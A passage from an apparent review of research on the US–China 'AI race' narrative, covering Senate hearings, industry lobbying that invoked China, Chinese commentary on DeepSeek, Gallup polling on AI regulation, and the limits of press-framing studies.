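The newspaper and strategy studies don't show how the narrative passes from one group to another. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) comes closer by tracing common assumptions through the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI. One is "AI nationalism", which includes the belief that the technology embodies American values. Industry witnesses first connected American values with lightly regulated AI, and several senators then took up the idea.

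Speaking order at a hearing is weak evidence of influence, because witnesses testify before senators respond, and senators had been talking about China since at least 2018. The flexibility of the argument about China is more surprising. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, cautioned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. Other opponents of regulation were saying at the time that China had hardly any rules, so American rules would give China the lead. These claims contradict each other, but both were useful to companies that wanted fewer rules.

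### The industry preprint of May 2026

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about race language in 2018. In a May 2026 preprint, Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors Liu, Hashim and Snell traced how technology companies have used the race narrative since 2017 to argue for chip controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the co-authors presented much of the evidence in Transformer, including Zuckerberg's testimony and Altman's reported pitch to intelligence officials.

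The strongest evidence concerns paid campaigns, because a company that pays for an argument presumably expects it to work. Marc Andreessen's firm funded a website that opposed California's SB 1047 and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran Facebook and television advertisements about an AI race with China. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm started a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

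The evidence about military contracts is less convincing. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China, that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, and that both companies won large contracts. But Scale's $249 million contract dates from 2022, so it can't have resulted from chief executive Alexandr Wang's 2023 warning to a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one.

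Like AI Now's 2023 timeline, the preprint relies on examples. Its search for companies that invoked China found many, but examples can't show how often the same companies lobbied without mentioning China, or how often the argument failed. The argument's record is mixed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against barring state AI laws, and research funding fell short of what NSCAI wanted, although Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

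Hashim edits Transformer, so the magazine was publicising its own editor's research. The magazine's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has also funded CSET, and so has supported both people who used the narrative and people who criticise it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's best-known claim comes from an earlier essay, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes. He concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The claim does not cover competition in AI generally, where the Chinese strategy documents do describe a rival to overtake.

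His narrower claim has decent support. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Graham Webster told Transformer that Americans have a heroic story in which one laboratory reaches AGI and opens a new era, and that he doesn't find it in most Chinese discussion.

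According to the preprint, the narrative also makes cooperation harder. Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark, reported by a critic of the narrative, but it describes a specific way that American rhetoric could affect Chinese policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

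### How Chinese writers read DeepSeek

Most of this research relies on English texts. The exceptions include a Lancaster study of 140 academic articles on military AI and a 2026 study by Liu and Widder. The latter compared how people discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1, using US government texts, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, Reddit, and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

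Reactions to DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips differed between groups. American officials thought US export controls were letting chips through and needed tightening. Xinhuanet saw a failed blockade and celebrated R1 with a phrase meaning "arrival out of nowhere". Engineers on Zhihu also cheered, but noted that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users mainly discussed Nvidia's share price.

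Both governments used the same model to support what they already believed. Liu and Widder describe this as a circle. Washington restricts chip exports, Nvidia makes weaker chips for China, a Chinese company does well with them, and officials treat its success as a reason for more restrictions. Similarly, companies build data centres because they believe that more computing power produces better AI, and people then cite the data centres as proof. This circularity helps to explain why the narrative survives events that might have weakened it, such as the release of a strong model that needed relatively few chips.

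Liu and Widder go further and say that the race is not a fact that the commentary describes, but their evidence can't show that. Comparing what people said about R1 shows how they interpreted it. Finding out whether the two countries are competing for the same thing would require looking at their plans, budgets and products. Liu and Widder also argue that technology enthusiasts in both countries see through the race. The Zhihu engineers do seem to have been more realistic than Xinhuanet, which is notable on a censored platform, but Reddit users who were watching Nvidia's shares may have cared more about their money than about who was winning.

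Chinese commentators outside the state media often accepted that there was a race. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that Qian Yaxu of Southwest Jiaotong University thought AI would decide the competition between China and the United States and that China had a strong chance of winning. Shen Yi of Fudan University made the more measured claim that DeepSeek could disrupt the technology industries of both countries. On 1 January 2026, Caixin said in the headline of its *Year in Review* (2026) that DeepSeek's breakthrough had rewritten the US–China AI race. The article was in English for a largely foreign audience, so its wording may reflect what foreign readers expect as much as how Chinese people talk.

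The editors of the *Beijing Cultural Review*, translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, described two paths for AI, one driven by America's runaway technology companies and a "human-centered" one represented by DeepSeek. In this account the two countries follow different paths, but their systems still compete, much as in the American contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI, with the roles reversed.

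### What Americans tell pollsters

Article counts don't measure whether readers agree with the articles. In a 2025 Gallup survey of American adults, conducted with Eric Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules.

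So most Americans reject a conclusion that politicians often draw from the race narrative, but they may still accept the narrative itself. Someone can believe that the United States is racing China and still has room for some rules, as Senator Blumenthal argued in 2023. Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed. The majority for safety might well have been smaller if the choice had been between safety and preventing a Chinese lead, which is how campaigners against regulation usually present it.

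### Agreement, conflict and missing years

The clearest finding shared by the studies is that competition dominates descriptions of AI. It was the most common of CSET's four frames, and in the two American newspapers it appeared more than nine times as often as cooperation. The studies also found that much of the framing comes from companies. Corporations were the source of 43 percent of the frames in those newspapers, governments 31 percent, and academic or other experts 10 percent.

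The studies disagree about when the narrative began and whether China shares it, in large part because they count different things. A researcher who includes Google's rivalry with Amazon will find a race well before 2017. One who looks for an official contest between the United States and China will find it growing from 2017 in both countries' documents. One who looks for a race to superintelligence will find it mostly in the United States and mostly after ChatGPT's release.

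| Texts | Years | Method |
|---|---|---|
| American news, press releases and investor sites | 2012–2020 | counting |
| *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* on Chinese technology | 2016–2020 | counting and close reading |
| American, Chinese and European official documents | 2016 to mid-2023 | close reading |
| Senate hearings on AI | 2023–2024 | close reading |
| American and Chinese texts about DeepSeek | 2025 | close reading |

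Both press counts in the table end in 2020 or earlier, so they do not cover Biden's chip controls, ChatGPT, the calls for a Manhattan Project, DeepSeek or the summits of 2026. Race language seems to have become much more common in those years, but AI coverage also grew enormously, so race language may not make up a larger share of it. AI coverage also grew in 2020, when the number of competition articles reached a record but their share of AI coverage did not.
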